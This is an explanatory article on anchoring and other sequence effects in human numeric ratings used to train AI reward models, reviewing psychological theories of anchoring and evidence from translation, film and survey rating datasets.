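# Anchoring on numeric rating scales in human feedback

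## What numeric ratings, anchors and comparisons are

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems employ people to judge the systems' output, often by rating it on a numeric scale. Anchoring occurs when an item or number that a rater has already seen influences the next score they give. Suppose a rater is scoring chatbot answers for helpfulness from 1 to 7. After six excellent answers, the rater gives a 4 to a decent answer that skips a step. The same answer might have earned a 5 after six poor ones, and in either case only the score goes into the dataset.

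The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it in the 1970s for estimates that stay too close to the value a person started from. The effect matters in AI work because developers train models on raters' scores.

### From a human score to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to train a language model on human feedback. Developers have a model that can already follow instructions write answers to a large set of prompts, and people score or compare the answers. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on those judgements. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is, perhaps 2.1 for a clear recipe and −0.4 for a muddled one. In the last step,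 the first model writes new answers, far more than any team of people could read, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from many samples.

A shifted human score gets into this process when developers fit the reward model, and it gets in most directly when that model learns from ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, call this the regression style: the reward model learns to predict the score itself, often on a five-point scale, and training shrinks the squared gap between prediction and score. Write *s* for the score on file, *q* for the score the rater would have given with no anchor about, and *a* for the shift, so that *s* = *q* + *a*. Squared-error training pushes the prediction for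 any kind of answer towards the average of *s*, which is the average of *q* plus the average of *a*. The rater only ever supplied the sum. Unless the developers also kept a record of what the rater had seen beforehand, they have no way to pull the two parts apart, and in the opening case the reward model learns that answers of that sort are worth a 4. (The quantity *q* is a bit of a fiction, since every answer but the first in a session comes after something.)

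If these shifts lower the ratings of every kind of answer by the same half point, the answers keep their order, which is most of what later training uses. The shifts do harm when they correlate with some feature of the answers. For example, if one system's outputs always appear straight after those of a much stronger system, raters may consistently mark them down, and the reward model will then learn to give lower scores to whatever is typical of that system's writing.

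The other common style of reward model learns from pairs. It usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their underlying scores. Shifted ratings can affect this kind of model too, because pairs can be made from ratings. Lambert describes a simple method that matches the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. An answer that was rated a point lower because it appeared alongside excellent ones could then be marked as the worse of a pair when it is in fact the better.

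### Ratings, comparisons and miscalibration

An absolute rating is a score for one item on a fixed scale, such as 5 out of 7 for helpfulness or 62 out of 100 for the accuracy of a translation. A Likert-style scale is a short scale of ordered points, usually with labels. Lambert gives a five-point example that runs from "very poor" for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to "excellent" for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. AI researchers use the name loosely for almost any quality score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and Lambert also applies it to scales on which raters state which of two answers, A or B, is better and by how much. A 4 in a dataset can therefore mean "good" or "B is better than A", so readers have to check whether the score rates one answer or compares two.

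A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better, sometimes including how much better, as in "answer B is slightly better than answer A". Annotators for Wang and colleagues first rated each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then compared the same two responses by picking one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh if neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers. They also point out that two responses may each deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable.

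The same choice between ratings and comparisons exists outside language. In a much-copied 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two video clips of an agent was better. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead had people watch short clips and rate each one by itself, for instance as good or bad.

Miscalibration occurs when the same score means different things to different raters, or to one rater in different sessions. One person's 4 may be another person's 6. Wang and Shah (2018) give two examples in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, a lenient reviewer gives everything between 0.6 and 1, while a stringent one never goes above 0.4. In the second, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to an extreme reviewer's 0.1, but the moderate reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the extreme reviewer's 0.9. A difference of 0.1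 in one reviewer's scores then corresponds to a difference of 0.8 in the other's, so adding a constant to one reviewer's scores will not correct the mismatch.

Wang and Shah use a general model of ratings. Each item *i* has a true value *x*<sub>i</sub>, each reviewer *j* has a private function *f*<sub>j</sub> that turns values into scores, and the recorded score is *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>). They assume almost nothing about *f*<sub>j</sub> except that it always rises, so a better item gets a higher score from the same reviewer. Anchoring breaks even that assumption, because if the function shifts within a session, a rater can give a 5 to a weaker answer and, half an hour later, a 4 to a stronger one. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) therefore uses a model in which the score depends on the item's position in the sequence as well as its quality.

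### Assimilation and contrast

An anchor can move a score in either direction. Assimilation is a shift towards the anchor, as when a mediocre answer gets a 5 because the last one got a 6. Contrast is a shift away from it, as happened to the decent answer after the six excellent ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) give examples of both in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. A very tall person makes others seem shorter (contrast), while one unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical too (assimilation). On rating websites, assimilation would look like the pattern described in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012), where people tend to give a low rating after a low one and a high rating after a high one.

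Researchers use "anchoring" in different senses, which can confuse readers. Beck and colleagues use it as another name for context effects in general, in both directions. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, stay closer to the original meaning, in which the annotator starts from the previous item's score and adjusts. Assimilation follows if the annotator attends mainly to what the two items have in common. They list contrast separately. The wider sense is more useful for human feedback, since an excellent answer distorts the data just as much whether it lowers the next score or raises it.

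"Sequence effect" is an even broader term for any dependence of a score on earlier items or scores, including some that have little to do with anchors. Mathur and colleagues mention the gambler's fallacy, in which a rater who has just answered "false" four times may feel that a "true" is due. Beck and colleagues add tiredness, which can make people settle for a good-enough answer late in a long batch, and practice, which can make their later answers more accurate. A trend in scores over a session is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of anchoring.

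### Where anchors come from

Anchors most commonly come from preceding items. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, usually judge items in batches, and each item leaves two possible anchors, its quality and the score the worker gave it. According to Mathur and colleagues, researchers normally shuffle the items once, when they create the batch, and show every worker the same order. This protects against runs of similar topics, but every worker still sees item 12 after item 11.

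Scored examples are a second source of anchors, which the task designer supplies, often for a good reason. A reference item has a known or stated score that fixes the meaning of the scale, so raters don't have to guess what a 5 looks like. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) examined a strong version of this practice. Workers judged the readability and coherence of chatbot replies by typing in any number they liked, and some of them saw a standard reply beside the item with its value set at 100. Earlier researchers had favoured such designs because raters agreed with one another more. Santhanam and colleagues asked whether the agreement might come from everyone anchoring on 100. This matters because agreement is the usual evidence that ratings are good, and a shared anchor would produce it even if the scores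 did not reflect the quality of the replies.

Examples without scores may have a similar effect. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* describes an experiment whose instructions included sample shapes, which the researchers later suspected workers had used as anchor points. The interface can also supply a number. In the translation ratings that Mathur and colleagues analysed, workers used a 100-point slider that started at the midpoint, which may have acted as an anchor.

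The last source of anchors is a number supplied by a model. Recommender systems have long displayed such numbers. A film site, for example, predicts that a user will give a film four stars and shows the prediction next to the box where the user enters a rating. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* tested the effect of such predictions in three controlled laboratory experiments, the first two with television programmes. AI developers now do much the same when a language model proposes a judgement and a person reviews it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied this practice with 410 annotators, but the model suggested labels, not numeric scores, so the results apply to rating scales only by analogy. Model-supplied anchors raise an extra worry because the human score is often meant to check the model, and a score that has moved towards the model's number is a poor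 check.

### Anchoring, leniency and noise

Anchoring is easy to confuse with leniency and noise, which also make scores differ. A score is roughly the sum of the item's quality, the rater's leniency, the anchoring shift and noise. Leniency is a rater's consistent tendency to give high scores, whatever they have just read. Noise is variation with no pattern. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings, notes that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions, and some of that variation is noise. The anchoring shift changes when the neighbouring items or the displayed numbers change.

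Leniency and anchoring need different corrections. The standard correction for leniency is to rescale each rater's scores. If a generous rater gives three answers 4, 5 and 6 and a colleague gives them 3, 4 and 5, subtracting each rater's own average turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1. Mathur and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, to correct for raters who spread their scores more widely than others. Rescaling can fail when raters differ in less regular ways. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Even where rescaling works, it does not remove anchoring. If one rater in one session gives the same decent answer a 4 after good answers and a 5 after bad ones, subtracting the rater's average lowers both scores equally, and the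 one-point gap remains.

Averaging ratings reduces noise. If single ratings have a noise variance of σ², the mean of *n* independent ratings has a variance of σ²/*n*, so fifteen raters cut it to a fifteenth. A shift that all fifteen share stays in the mean. When everyone sees the batch in the same order, everyone rates a decent answer after the same excellent ones, and the mean score is too low by roughly as much as each individual score. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker. The shifts then differ from worker to worker and behave like additional noise, which more raters can average away. The average pull of the whole pool of items remains, but it is about the same for every item. Shuffling does not help against a scored example that stays on the screen or a prediction printed beside the item, because every rater sees those whatever the order.

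Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a parallel argument about stress and other passing states of the rater. If the effects of these states are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference, they average out as the dataset grows, but if they keep pushing judgements in the same direction, they persist and enter the reward model. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, about pairwise labels, which might seem less exposed to such bias. The same reasoning applies directly to anchors.

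### Size and history

How much a shift in ratings matters depends on how far apart the items are. A one-point shift on a seven-point scale is a serious error if the systems being compared differ by half a point on average, but a minor one if they differ by three points. It also matters whether the shift lasts for one item or a whole session. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question about this kind of data.

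Lambert reports that common practice is now to train on relative judgements, with ratings often kept only as supplementary information. According to Wang and Shah, the traditional argument for rankings is that different people use different ranges of scores to express the same preferences. This miscalibration between raters would be a reason to prefer comparisons even if no rater anchored, so the move away from ratings does not by itself show that developers were responding to anchoring.

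## Psychological theories of how a judgement becomes a number

To rate an answer, a person forms an impression of how good it is and then picks a number on the scale to match it. An anchor could change the impression, making the answer seem better or worse, or it could change only which number seems to fit. Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these happens, mostly using questions that have a correct answer, such as the length of a river. The distinction matters for human feedback because a pairwise comparison removes the number but still depends on the impression.

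### Adjusting from a starting value

One account of anchoring is that people start from a number and adjust too little. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

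People can also supply the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result.

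Even the form of a question can suggest a starting point. One group named values for quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They chose each value so that, in their judgement, the odds were 9 to 1 that the true figure lay on a particular side of it. A second group received the median of these values for each quantity and stated the odds. Their answers should have been about 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, as though they had started from even odds or from the value they were given.

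In a rating task, the starting value could be the last score, an example score in the instructions or the midpoint of a slider. The rater adjusts from there and stops at the first score that seems acceptable. If any score from 3 to 5 is acceptable for a middling answer, a rater who starts from 7 stops at 5 and one who starts from 1 stops at 3. The account therefore predicts assimilation, in which scores are pulled towards the starting value, and predicts a stronger pull when raters are in a hurry.

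Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), object that this explanation only works if the anchor lies outside the range of acceptable answers. They cite an experiment on a house listed at $74,900, in which anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted people's estimates although all were believable prices. The objection applies fairly strongly to a seven-point scale, where the previous score is often acceptable for the next answer too. By this explanation, a rater who starts from an acceptable 4 has no reason to move and should repeat it.

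Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) found little support for the prediction that hurry increases anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports their four studies with 898 people, for which they fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints of half or double the true length. Their estimates averaged about 1,570 km more after high hints than after low ones, but a two-minute limit on the task did not significantly widen the gap. Another study used standard quiz questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood, and also found strong anchoring, which a seven-second limit did not increase. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Röseler and colleagues reject the idea that people adjust steadily in one direction. They still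 think some adjustment model is the most promising explanation, perhaps one in which people move back and forth, though that would be harder to refute.

The other two studies changed the response format and are closer to rating work. When participants estimated the distances between cities by clicking on a line, like a slider, their estimates moved away from the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. The anchor was also marked on the line, and a follow-up testing whether the response format caused the reversal was inconclusive. The result is still a good reason not to apply effect sizes from typed estimates to rating interfaces.

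When participants instead chose between two possible answers, the researchers detected no anchoring. This is only weak evidence in favour of pairwise comparisons, because 60 of the planned 100 people took part, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants also chose between two numbers for one item, whereas a pairwise comparison asks people to choose the better of two items.

### Recalling what fits the anchor

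Strack and Mussweiler's theory, selective accessibility, is that an anchor changes the impression itself by bringing to mind facts that fit the anchor. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person tests the idea that it is 3,000 miles long and looks for facts that fit, such as how much of the United States it crosses. Those facts are still in mind when the person estimates the length. Similarly, a rater who has just given a 7 might ask whether the next answer is as good, look for its strengths and end up with a higher opinion of it.

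If anchors work by bringing facts to mind, they should have much less effect when those facts are irrelevant. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some first said whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (the high anchor) or 25 metres (the low anchor), then estimated its height or its width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. If the anchor were purely a starting value, it should have had a similar effect in both cases.

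The same test would be easy to run on raters of AI output. Some would score an answer's helpfulness after seeing a high score for helpfulness, and others after seeing one for a different quality, such as brevity. Selective accessibility predicts a much larger shift in the first group, but the shifts should be about equal if the earlier score serves only as a starting number.

Strack and Mussweiler also reversed the effect. Students said whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was above or below a given figure, and then estimated the temperature either there or in Hawaii. The researchers combined the results with those from a similar question about the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. Estimates moved towards the anchor when both questions were about the same place or person, and away from it when they were about different ones. This experiment and the one on buildings had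 only eight people in each condition, so the direction of the results deserves more attention than their size.

A third experiment, with 67 students, measured response times. Students took longer over the comparison when the anchor was plausible, and were then quicker to give their own estimate, as if they had already done some of the thinking. Absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 km for the German river Elbe, also shifted the estimates.

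Later researchers have mostly failed to find the mechanism proposed by selective accessibility theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, ran four experiments with a test from an earlier study, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, and a fifth with a different method. None supported the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Bahník tested the theory more directly by asking people to name an example of the target's category just after comparing the target with an anchor. Under the theory, a high anchor should bring large examples to mind, but the anchors did not have this effect.

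Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. The dispute is not quite over, since *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* reports a result in its favour, and a recent conference paper, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, argues that both mechanisms operate. The failed tests count against a claim about memory, such as what a quiz-taker remembers about a river. They leave open whether an anchor can change what a rater notices in an answer on the screen.

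### Distorting the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the response scale, not their impression of the item. According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), their theory holds that thinking about a small number makes large numbers feel larger. Someone who has just considered the weight of a small dog may picture a giraffe the same way as before, but 1,000 kilograms now feels heavier, so they estimate the giraffe's weight at 700. Similarly, a rater who has just given a 2 may feel that a 6 is very high praise and give the next answer a 5, even though their opinion of that answer hasn't changed.

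For a single rating, this prediction matches that of adjustment or selective accessibility, that the score moves towards the anchor. The predictions differ when people also express the judgement in another way. If the anchor has changed raters' impression, the shift should also appear when they choose between two answers or say how much they would pay for each, but it should disappear in those responses if the anchor has distorted only the seven-point scale.

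Scale distortion also implies that recent numbers should matter most. *Anchoring without scale distortion* describes a test in which people saw an anchor for one quantity, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and then estimated the original quantity. The anchor still influenced the estimate, while the last number they had considered before estimating had little effect. This counts against the theory, because the twelve other numbers should have largely reset the scale. If the result carries over to ratings, a model's suggested score for an answer would be a stronger anchor than the score the rater gave to the previous answer.

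The evidence leaves open the possibility of scale distortion in some settings. *Anchoring in sequential judgments* (Frederick and Mochon, 2013) argues that the conditions required for anchoring are much more restrictive than some theories suggest and much less restrictive than others do.

### Fitting the scale to the batch

Range-frequency theory is older than the other accounts and was about ratings from the start. Allen Parducci developed it in the 1960s, partly from experiments in which people judged the sizes of squares. In this theory the whole set of items acts as the anchor. People try to give each part of the scale an equal share of the range of items, and they also try to use each score equally often. When the items are unevenly spaced these aims conflict, and the rating is a compromise:

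judgement = *w* × (position in the range) + (1 − *w*) × (position in the ranking)

Both positions run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. An item's position in the range is its distance from the worst item, divided by the distance between the worst and best items. Its position in the ranking is the number of items below it, divided by the number of other items. The weight *w* is usually about 0.5 in experiments. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score is 1 plus 6 times the judgement.

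Suppose a rater sees two batches of five answers, and each answer's true quality is known on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Batch A: quality | Batch A: score | Batch B: quality | Batch B: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 70 | 2.95 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 80 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 5.5 | 90 | 5.65 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The answer with quality 80 is three quarters of the way up both the range and the ranking in batch A, so it scores 1 + 6 × 0.75 = 5.5. In batch B, it is 0.6 of the way up the range and halfway up the ranking, which average to 0.55. The same answer therefore scores only 1 + 6 × 0.55 = 4.3, because the other answers in the batch are different.

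Scores from different batches can reverse the true order. The answer of quality 60 in batch A gets 4.0, while the answer of quality 70 in batch B gets 2.95. A developer who used these ratings to build preference pairs across batches would train a reward model to score the worse answer higher. The order within each batch is correct, so pairs from a single batch would avoid this error.

The averages are just as misleading. Batch B's mean quality is much higher than the other batch's (78 against 60), but its mean score is only slightly higher (4.18 against 4.0). If each batch came from a different AI system, the ratings would show almost none of the difference between the systems. Subtracting each batch's mean score, as one would to correct for leniency, still leaves the answer of quality 60 (at 0) above the answer of quality 70 (at −1.23).

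Real shifts are probably smaller than these, because raters remember earlier batches and a label such as "excellent" should stop some of them from giving a 7 to the best item in a poor batch.

A researcher could separate range-frequency theory from the others by keeping the preceding item and its score the same and changing the rest of the batch. Adjustment and scale distortion concern a number the rater has just considered, so they give little reason to expect the next score to change, but under range-frequency theory it would. Speech researchers have run a related test by changing the range of quality that listeners heard. A stricter version would keep the best and worst items and add several good ones in between. The range would stay the same, but a middling item would rank lower and, under range-frequency theory, receive a lower score.

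The formula assumes that the rater knows the range, which nobody does at the start of a session. *A theory based intervention* (Fasold, 2015) describes the idea that judges work out how to use the scale as a series goes on. A judge who calls the first performance "good" may then see a far better one and have to put both in the same category. Judges can prevent this by avoiding extreme scores early on, so an excellent answer may score lower at the start of a session than it would later.

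### When scores move towards or away from an anchor

After a rater gives a superb answer a 7, both the answer and the number can act as anchors for the next score. According to range-frequency theory, the superb answer makes the next one look worse by comparison, while adjustment and scale distortion both imply that the 7 raises the next score. These effects could partly cancel, so a small average effect of the previous item does not show that raters ignored it.

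Perceived similarity may help to determine whether a judgement moves towards a standard (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). In *'Everything is relative'*, Mussweiler distinguishes people who look for similarities between an item and the standard, which leads to assimilation, from people who look for differences, which leads to contrast. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, applied the idea to gymnastics and found that Olympic gymnasts' scores moved towards the score of the gymnast before them. The experimental evidence, recounted in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, is more telling: judges who believed that successive gymnasts had the same nationality showed assimilation, while judges who believed the nationalities differed showed contrast.

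The Olympic records are weaker evidence because the order of the gymnasts was not random. If coaches send out their gymnasts in order of ability, consecutive gymnasts will get similar scores even if the judges score each one independently. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that scores rose over the course of a competition but did not depend on the gymnast immediately before. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found a contrast effect at the 2012 and 2016 Games, where pairs of divers scored higher after a poor dive than after a good one. Kramer suggests that judging a synchronised pair makes judges attend to differences. This is plausible, but an explanation based on similarity can fit almost any result if researchers decide what the judges were attending to only after seeing the scores.

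How extreme the anchor is also matters. Strack and Mussweiler cite work in which an animal seemed more ferocious after people thought of a moderately ferocious animal, but less ferocious after they thought of an extremely ferocious one. Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, found contrast only when people rated the earlier and later items on the same dimension, and then only for the first item they rated. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* presents its own evidence of assimilation among trained markers, but says that early experiments with untrained markers found contrast, with mediocre essays scoring higher after poor essays than after good ones.

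For AI feedback, this suggests that a rater who sees several answers in a similar style may score them too close together. A glaringly bad answer among them would be more likely to raise the score of the next one. Both predictions are guesses based on other kinds of judgement.

Screen layout could also affect ratings. In experiments on faces, Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987) found that an unattractive face got higher ratings when it appeared beside an attractive one and lower when it came after one. Showing two answers side by side may therefore narrow the apparent gap between them.

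### Why the difference between impression and scale matters

A rater's score can be written as *f*(*v*), where *v* is the rater's impression of an answer and *f* is the way the rater turns impressions into scores. An anchor that changes only *f* can turn a 5 into a 4, but it cannot affect which of two answers the rater prefers, because the rater picks the one with the higher *v*. An anchor that changes *v* can affect the preference. For example, if two answers strike a rater as worth 60 and 65 out of 100 and an anchor lowers the second impression by 10, the rater now prefers the first answer, and the recorded choice is wrong. If the anchor lowers both impressions by 10, the shifts cancel, as the algebra of comparisons requires, and the order stays the same.

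Comparisons should therefore help more when an anchor changes how raters use the scale than when it changes their impression of what they are rating. If the scale distortion theory is right, comparisons should remove most of the problem. The same is true of the adjustment theory, since a rater who doesn't have to give a number has nothing to adjust from. If the selective accessibility theory is right, comparisons may remove little of the problem.

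Parducci thought range-frequency theory described how context changes the judgement a rater experiences, so that a decent answer seems worse among superb ones. People often treat it instead as a theory of how raters use response scales. The distinction matters less here than one might expect, because the formula keeps items in the right order within a shared context. Under either interpretation, a rater who compares two answers in the same context should choose correctly.

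Asking raters how much better one answer is, as Wang and colleagues did with a six-option scale, reintroduces a response scale into the comparison. After a run of pairs in which one answer was much better, a rater may still pick the better answer but call an ordinary difference "slightly better".

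## What records of past ratings show about the previous item

Many rating projects record who scored each item and in what order, so researchers can look for anchoring in ordinary rating work, which is more relevant to AI feedback than laboratory questions about rivers and cathedrals. However, a rater's mood, tiredness or taste can produce much the same pattern as an anchor.

### Measuring the pull of the previous score

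The method used by Mathur and colleagues needs three numbers for each judgement: the score, the score that the same person gave just before, and some separate measure of how good the item is. They fitted this equation:

*Y*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*Y*<sub>t−1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*G*<sub>t</sub> + noise

*Y*<sub>t</sub> is a worker's score for item *t*, *Y*<sub>t−1</sub> is their previous score, and *G*<sub>t</sub> is the item's quality, measured by expert scores or, if there were none, by the average score from many workers. If workers judged each item only on its merits, quality would explain the scores and β<sub>1</sub> would be close to zero. A positive β<sub>1</sub> indicates assimilation, and a negative one indicates contrast.

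If β<sub>1</sub> is 0.1 and a worker scores two equally good translations, one just after giving a 90 and the other just after giving a 40, the equation predicts that the first will score five points higher. Without *G*, the method would not work when good translations come together, because they should get a run of high scores even without anchoring.

For yes-or-no labels, Mathur and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a "yes". A negative coefficient is harder to interpret in this case because the gambler's fallacy would also produce one.

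### Translation scores

Their largest dataset is also the closest to AI feedback, because people were grading a machine's output. Workers read machine translations of Spanish news and used a 100-point slider to rate how much of a reference translation's meaning each one kept. At least 15 workers rated each of the 12 batches of 100 sentence pairs, and everyone who rated a batch saw its pairs in the same order. Each batch included deliberately damaged translations, translations by human experts and repeats to identify workers who weren't paying attention. The project rejected workers whose scores were clearly bad. Mathur and colleagues divided the rest into good and moderate, then standardised each worker's scores to remove differences in leniency.

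The table gives β<sub>1</sub> for each group, over the whole batch and over each third of it.

| Workers | Whole batch | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but the effect on good workers is small. Raising the previous score by one standard deviation raised the next by 0.03, while a one-unit rise in the quality measure raised it by 0.74. For rejected workers the figures were 0.19 and 0.26, so the previous score mattered nearly as much as the translation's quality. Good and moderate workers also became less dependent on the previous score over the batch. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these workers were still working out how to use the scale early on, which fits the idea that judges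 learn the range of quality as they go.

The researchers then grouped translations by the score of the one before. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. If scores on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be about a quarter of a point. Averaging scores from more workers reduced the gap only slowly, to 0.14 with five workers, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

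These results are not quite consistent. The top and bottom thirds of a worker's scores are a little over two standard deviations apart on average, so a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of about 0.07, well short of 0.18. The quality measure probably explains part of the difference. For translations, it was the average score from workers who had all seen the same order. If they all scored a sentence higher because it followed a good one, the average rose too, and the equation counted the rise as quality. The coefficient is therefore probably too low. The 0.18 gap, on the other hand, isn't adjusted for quality at all. With only 12 fixed orders, good translations may have followed other good ones slightly too often by chance, which would have widened the gap, although chance could equally have narrowed it.

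### Yes-or-no labels and emotion ratings

Two other tasks had only two possible answers. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, a positive answer lowered the odds that the next answer would be positive by about 16% in the sentence task (coefficient −0.169) and 43% in the event task (coefficient −0.567).

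The gambler's fallacy seems the more natural explanation, since a true statement does not obviously make the next one look false. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found the same alternation among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and it was stronger after long streaks. They also favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation but could not completely rule out contrast. The event task is a choice between two items, so pairwise comparisons may be open to the same fallacy.

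Emotion ratings showed less evidence of anchoring. Workers scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, joy and four other emotions, and also rated how positive or negative each headline was. No single emotion had a significant coefficient. The pooled coefficient was −0.03, but it was only −0.01 and not significant among workers whose scores tracked the experts'. Mathur and colleagues point out that six other ratings came between one anger score and the next, which may have weakened any anchor. Each emotion also had only 1,000 ratings, probably too few to detect a coefficient as small as the one for translations. If the spacing did reduce anchoring, AI raters who score several qualities of each answer may be partly protected too.

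### Why averages survive and single scores do not

Averaged over 15 workers, translation scores were 0.05 below the overall mean after a low-scoring sentence, 0.02 below after a middling one, and 0.07 above after a high-scoring one. In a random order, each translation system's output falls into these three groups about equally often and the shifts add up to zero, so Mathur and colleagues expected little effect on the ranking of systems. But they noted that someone could deliberately lower a system's score by always placing its output after bad translations.

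However, each individual translation's score still has its own shift. Mathur and colleagues warn against using such scores to train automatic metrics, which are programs that learn from human scores how to grade translations. A reward model does essentially the same job for chatbot answers.

The effect on a reward model depends on how developers use the scores. If answers are rated in random order, the shift is unrelated to an answer's content, so it will mostly act as noise when a model is trained on many thousands of answers. The model will need more data but should not learn a false preference. The harm is more direct when developers turn ratings into pairs. If two answers differ by 0.1 standard deviations in quality, and the worse one followed a good answer while the better one followed a bad one, a shift of 0.12 is enough to reverse their ranking.

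### When good items come in runs

Differences in film quality can badly mislead an analysis of anchoring in past ratings. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* analysed about a million ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. After rating a film that averaged below 2 stars, users gave the next film 2.72 stars on average, compared with 4.16 after a film that averaged above 4.5.

Nearly all of the 1.44-star gap arose because people rated good films soon after other good films and bad films soon after other bad ones, which leaves little that anchoring could explain. When each rating is compared with the film's own average, the gap shrinks to about 0.09 stars. Ratings after very poor films were 0.054 stars below that average, and ratings after excellent films were 0.033 stars above it.

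The researchers also adjusted the ratings for film and user averages and measured the correlation between each user's consecutive ratings. More than 70% of users had a positive correlation, compared with less than half when the researchers shuffled the order. But shuffling removes the effect of rating similar films in a row as well as any effect of anchoring. Someone who loves westerns and rates six of them in a row will rate each one above its average even without anchoring.

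Even a weak correlation between neighbouring items, in something the quality measure misses, can look like anchoring. Suppose the missing factor accounts for 30% of the variation in scores and has a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring items. The regression will then give a coefficient of 0.03, the same as for good translation workers, with no anchoring at all. The translation batches are less exposed to this problem because their order was random, and a separate random order for each rater is even safer.

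*Modeling Anchoring Effects in Sequential Likert Scale Questions* (Hitczenko, 2013) uses data from a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. In it, 3,177 people rated eight ways of paying, such as cash and credit cards, on five-point scales for cost, security and four other characteristics. The survey gave each person one of six orders at random. If people who like cash also tend to like credit cards, that should be equally true wherever the two appear in the list, so extra similarity between their ratings when they are next to each other suggests anchoring.

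In Hitczenko's model, the response is a weighted average of the person's own opinion and their previous response:

response = *w* × (own opinion) + (1 − *w*) × (previous response)

The estimates of *w* averaged 0.92, so the previous response got about 8% of the weight. That share ranged from 4% for convenience to 12% for cost, and was significant for all six characteristics. When Hitczenko ran the method on ten simulated datasets with no anchoring, the estimated share was at most 1.5%.

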